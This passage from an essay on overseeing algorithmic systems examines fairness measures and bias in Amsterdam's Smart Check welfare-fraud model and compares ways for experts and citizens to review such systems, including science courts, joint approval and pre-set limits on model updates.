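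Amsterdam's Smart Check shows how much can depend on the choice of measure. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports tested the system. The table shows the test results for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
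| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share with nothing to investigate among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on every measure except the last, the share of flags that were mistaken, which was higher for Dutch applicants. Amsterdam decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the last measure reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. Someone could reasonably object that a flag should be equally likely to be correct for either group. The city could not fully satisfy both views, because when groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, making a model fairer by one measure generally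 makes it less fair by another.

The same thing could happen in the city with 10,000 applicants. Suppose 140 of the 200 frauds it catches are by women and the other 60 by men. Then 550 of the 690 flagged women (80 per cent) and 250 of the 310 flagged men (81 per cent) are honest. The vendor could truthfully report that its flags are equally reliable for both sexes, even though an honest woman is twice as likely as an honest man to face an investigation.

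Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists have to make value judgements. Richard Rudner held that they make one whenever they decide that the evidence for a claim is strong enough, because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists can report a probability and let others decide what to do about it. The city's experts could say there is a 90 per cent chance that the system treats honest women worse, and let the citizens decide whether that justifies suspending it. This would keep the experts from setting the standard of proof, but they would still have chosen to study women rather than, for example, parents.

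A more practical answer is to involve citizens before the experts measure anything. The citizens would say which groups and harms worry them, see the results by several measures, and have the experts do more work if something was missing. This takes longer, and citizens can ask only about harms they think of.

Jasanoff's objection also has a limit, because even if values determine which question the experts ask, they don't determine the answer. If the experts report that the system flags 11 per cent of honest women, that figure is right or wrong whoever asked for it. The division of labour is therefore sound for working out the answers, but the experts should not choose the questions alone.

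### Kantrowitz's science court

In 1967 the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed the most ambitious plan for separating facts from values, an institution for what he called "mixed decisions". These decisions combine new science with political or moral questions, and governments often have to make them before scientists agree. Kantrowitz distrusted scientific advisory committees because their members often had preconceived ideas and did not answer to the public, according to *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010). He wanted to separate the scientific part of a decision from the political and moral part, and the role of judge from that of advocate.

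In 1976, a presidential task force turned this into a detailed plan, which newspapers called the "science court". The judges would be scientists from fields close to the dispute but not involved in it (Banks, 1980, *The Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*). Experts on both sides would testify and be cross-examined, and the judges would then publish a report.

Suppose such a court examines the welfare system. The vendor's expert testifies that it sorts 91 per cent of applications correctly. His opponent asks what share a system that flagged nobody would sort correctly, and he has to answer 97 per cent. He then asks her whether flagged women are more likely to be honest than flagged men, and she has to admit that they are not. A committee looking for agreed wording might have left out both answers. The judges could confirm all these figures, but would have no authority to decide which should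 matter most.

President Ford supported the idea, but critics called it naive and unworkable at a public forum in September 1976 and afterwards, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. Supporters expected a full-scale trial, but Ford lost the election that November, political support declined, and the plan had stalled by 1978.

The science court came closest to hearing a real case in a dispute over a high-voltage power line across farmland in western Minnesota. Oxford Political Review's *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* (2024) states that Minnesota implemented a science court for this dispute, but Jurs reports that nobody tested the procedure on it. The farmers rejected the court as a ploy to give power to unelected experts. Their reaction is understandable, because a ruling on the scientific facts could not have explained why the line should cross their land.

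Zeynep Pamuk, a political theorist, wants to revive Kantrowitz's science court without its central principle, the separation of facts from values. Pamuk (2022), in *Politics and Expertise*, describes the original as a contest between rival scientists before a panel of scientist judges. She would keep the contest but replace the judges with a jury of citizens, who would consider facts and values together and give non-binding advice on policy. Her approach starts from the view that scientific knowledge is tentative and uncertain, according to Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022). If experts disagree for good reasons, citizens should hear the disagreement instead of a single agreed answer.

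In the welfare case, Pamuk's jury could conclude that the risk to honest women matters more than the equal reliability of the flags. However, jurors might side with the better speaker, and a vendor can afford to hire a good one. A debate between two sides can also make a question seem unsettled when nearly all the evidence points one way. Jurors would therefore need their own adviser, and the critics would need money to prepare their case.

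There is little evidence on how well such a jury would work. Gavi's *Could 'Science Courts' help build public trust?* describes a University of Minnesota course, taught since 2018, in which students argue opposing sides of a scientific issue before a jury of local volunteers. Topics have included federal investment in nuclear power. The course shows that volunteers will listen to such arguments, but not how they would deal with a company whose contract depended on their verdict.

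### Joint approval

Experts and citizens can also check each other if each body votes on the same proposal. In the 1980s the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared organisations where a project needs two people's approval with those where either person can approve it. Their reasoning also applies to changes to an AI system.

Suppose an expert body and a citizen body each approve 90 per cent of the sound changes a vendor proposes and 20 per cent of the harmful ones, and they make their mistakes independently. If both must approve a change, a sound one has an 81 per cent chance of passing (0.9 × 0.9) and a harmful one has a 4 per cent chance (0.2 × 0.2). If approval by either body is enough, a change fails only when both reject it, so the chance of passing rises to 99 per cent for a sound change and 36 per cent for a harmful one.

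| Rule | Sound changes passed, of 80 | Harmful changes passed, of 20 | Harmful changes passed when both bodies rely on the developer's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 72 | 4 | 4 |
| Both must approve | about 65 | 0.8 | about 3.1 |
| Either can approve | about 79 | about 7 | about 4.9 |

Requiring approval from both bodies blocks about seven more sound changes and about three more harmful ones than a single body does. That is worthwhile if a harmful change does more than 2.25 times as much damage as a sound change does good. If it does less, the city would do better to let either body approve changes. In this example, a single body never gives the best results, although it is cheaper to run.

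Changes that expose many more honest people to investigation seem a good case for joint approval because they would probably exceed the 2.25 ratio, unlike a correction to a misspelled street name.

The last column shows what happens when the two bodies rely on the same evidence. Suppose the developer supplies all the test results, and these don't reveal the faults in three of the 20 harmful changes. Both bodies approve those three. Each still approves four harmful changes in total, so on average each approves one of the other 17, but rarely the same one. Joint approval then passes about 3.1 harmful changes instead of 0.8. The second body now stops only about one harmful change that a single body would have passed, compared with about three when their mistakes were independent. It still blocks about seven sound changes, so requiring both approvals is worthwhile only if a harmful change does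 nearly eight times as much damage as a sound one does good.

Even outside investigators can struggle to avoid this dependence. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from giving Lighthouse Reports the records of individual applicants, so the journalists designed tests and the city ran them. The journalists saw no sign that the city had altered the results, but the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier figures. A second body is more useful if it has evidence that did not pass through the developer. The experts could investigate a random sample of low-scoring applications, and the citizens could collect accounts from people who had been investigated.

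### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, experts tested a system called Smart Check, and a council representing welfare recipients assessed it separately. The city began designing the system in 2019, the year a scandal broke over the national government's use of an algorithm to look for child care benefit fraud. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of the city's investigations of welfare applications found nothing wrong. Amsterdam hoped an algorithm would help it investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those flagged. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought it could spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

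The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of model whose scores people can trace to particular facts. According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, when the model flagged an application, one employee would check whether it needed investigation, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

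The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. Its 15 members, who included welfare recipients and their advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. After two more meetings, they wrote in March 2022 that the city should stop. They argued that scoring everyone was "disproportionate" because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a research site about the city, they also considered it discriminatory to treat age as a risk factor and objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control. The developers removed age and some other variables but continued the project.

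In May 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions, which few agencies do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

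The developers then gave some past cases more weight in the training data and others less, according to the applicant's nationality. This nearly eliminated the difference between Western and non-Western applicants, but the model became less fair to full-time parents. Hans de Zwart, the digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women.

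The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and scored nearly 1,600 real applications. The model's bias had reversed. It was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants. It also flagged more people than the city intended. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, because more than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A higher threshold could have fixed the excess flags, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

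openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the model seemed to perform better than the old method, produced fewer mistaken flags and had an inconclusive result on bias. Lighthouse Reports' version is more convincing because it published its data and code, whereas the site gives no figures. But neither can say much about how the model compared with caseworkers on the same applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, it had replaced their initial screening during the pilot, so the city had no direct comparison.

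In November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to end the project. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped it because he could not rule out discrimination. The elected city council, which had learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, supported his decision the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €535,000.

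### What each group saw

The analysts found things that the Participation Council could not have discovered in its meetings. They measured how much the bias changed after the reweighting and showed that the caseworkers were biased too. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory, but its members could not have said how discriminatory it was, or that it disadvantaged Dutch applicants more than others.

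The council members asked whether the city should score every applicant to find the few who committed fraud. The reviewers who approved Smart Check may have done their jobs competently, but they could not answer that question by checking privacy safeguards or a bias test. The members also knew what it was like to depend on an office that distrusts its clients. They would have preferred the city to deal with the rising cost of living and the paperwork recipients must complete.

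Still, the pilot didn't prove the council right about everything. Its members objected before the first test, and Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that any result would have persuaded them. Nobody predicted that the bias would reverse, and the city discovered it only by trying the model on new applications. This is a strong argument for testing a system in use even after every reviewer has approved it.

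Stopping Smart Check also sent applicants back to the caseworkers whom the city's analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but has postponed it several times. If the council had been able to veto the project in March 2022, the city would have saved money and avoided the pilot, but it might never have measured its caseworkers' bias. A veto over live use alone would still have let the city measure that bias by testing the model on past files.

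### Three ways to connect experts and citizens

The city could combine experts and citizens in three ways. Experts could advise an elected board that makes the decisions, or they could make the decisions themselves, subject to an elected board's veto. A single board could also include both groups. The table compares these structures.

| | Experts advise an elected board | Elected board may veto experts | One mixed board |
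|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Board waits for advice, then decides | Slow if every decision needs the board's consent | One meeting can settle the matter |
| Deadlock | Unlikely, since the board decides | A veto leaves the existing system running | Unlikely with an odd number of votes |
| Blame | Falls mainly on the board | Each body can blame the other | Hard to assign unless votes are public |
| Whom a vendor must win over | A majority of the board, or the experts who supply its figures | Both bodies to pass a bad change, either one to block a good one | A majority of members, or the specialists whom the others follow |

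A veto looks safest for a new system, because a disagreement keeps it out of use. But suppose the welfare system is already running, and the experts want to change it to protect honest women. If the board vetoes the change because the system would catch fewer frauds, the biased version stays in use. The city could prevent this by requiring both bodies to renew their approval every year and stopping the system if they disagreed.

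If the experts only advise, voters know who made the decision, but a board can ignore an unpopular finding about women shortly before an election. The board should therefore have to publish the experts' advice and explain in writing why it rejected any of it. Advisers can also have too much influence. If they show the board only the three thresholds in the first table, the board cannot ask for a separate limit on investigations of women unless someone tells it that this is possible.

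A mixed board lets a welfare applicant question a statistician before either has made up their mind. It suits decisions in which facts and values are hard to separate, such as the choice of a fairness measure. But the applicant may hesitate to contradict the statistician on statistics, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the board approved a fraud-detection system because its figures were good or because the members gave priority to catching fraud.

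Amsterdam now has an advisory council open to both experts and citizens. In January 2024, two months after Smart Check ended, the city council abolished the Participation Council. According to the official notice, which does not mention Smart Check, an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). A year later, the city set up a successor with six to twelve members under the *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). In October 2025 it opened the new council to people with relevant expertise or experience, while aiming for at least six members who are clients or representatives of client organisations (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025).

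The city executive appoints the members and non-voting chair of the new council, which reviews the executive's policies. The executive can also dismiss a member for poor performance or "other weighty reasons". Former members of the Participation Council, including van der Vliet, cannot serve. The stated purpose of this rule is to give other people a turn. The city also provides staff to help members write their advice. Because members depend on the executive for their seats, information and clerical help, the mix of experts and clients does little to make the council independent, though these arrangements may be sensible ways to support busy volunteers.

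### When the system changes between meetings

A vendor can retrain a model faster than Amsterdam's new council or the bodies proposed for the UN's AI panel can respond. The Amsterdam council has six weeks to answer a request for advice and can extend this once by up to four weeks, and the executive may ignore advice that arrives late. In the Oxford plan for the UN panel, Morse and colleagues wanted the council of states to meet three times a year and the expert committee monthly.

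If the city's vendor updates its system every month and the board meets every three months, the system may change three times between meetings. Holding every update until the board meets would delay fixes for errors that harm honest women, and requiring two bodies to approve each update would make the delay longer. If updates take effect immediately, the board will usually be discussing a version that is no longer in use.

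Ter-Minassian gives speed as a main argument for expert leadership, and cites pandemic lockdowns as a case where expertise had to override public opinion. Epidemiologists could estimate how many infections a lockdown would prevent, but deciding how much lost schooling that was worth was a value judgment. An emergency is a good reason to let experts act first, but not to let them settle such judgments permanently.

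The citizens could instead set limits in advance. For example, they could allow the system to send no more than 800 honest people a year to investigators, and require the rates at which it sends honest men and honest women to stay within two percentage points of each other. The experts could then approve within days any update that met both limits. If the live system exceeded a limit, the experts could suspend it immediately, and the citizens would have to meet within a month to confirm or lift the suspension. American law has allowed a similar approach for medical devices since 2022, when Congress let the regulator approve a manufacturer's plan for changes before the changes are made.

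A vendor could still get around the limits by making many small changes that each look harmless compared with the previous version, so the experts should compare every update with the version the citizens last approved. The limits should also cover bias for or against a group, and include more than the groups that worried people at the start. A rule that protected only men and non-Dutch applicants, the groups at greater risk in Smart Check's first test, would have missed the bias against women and Dutch applicants in the pilot.
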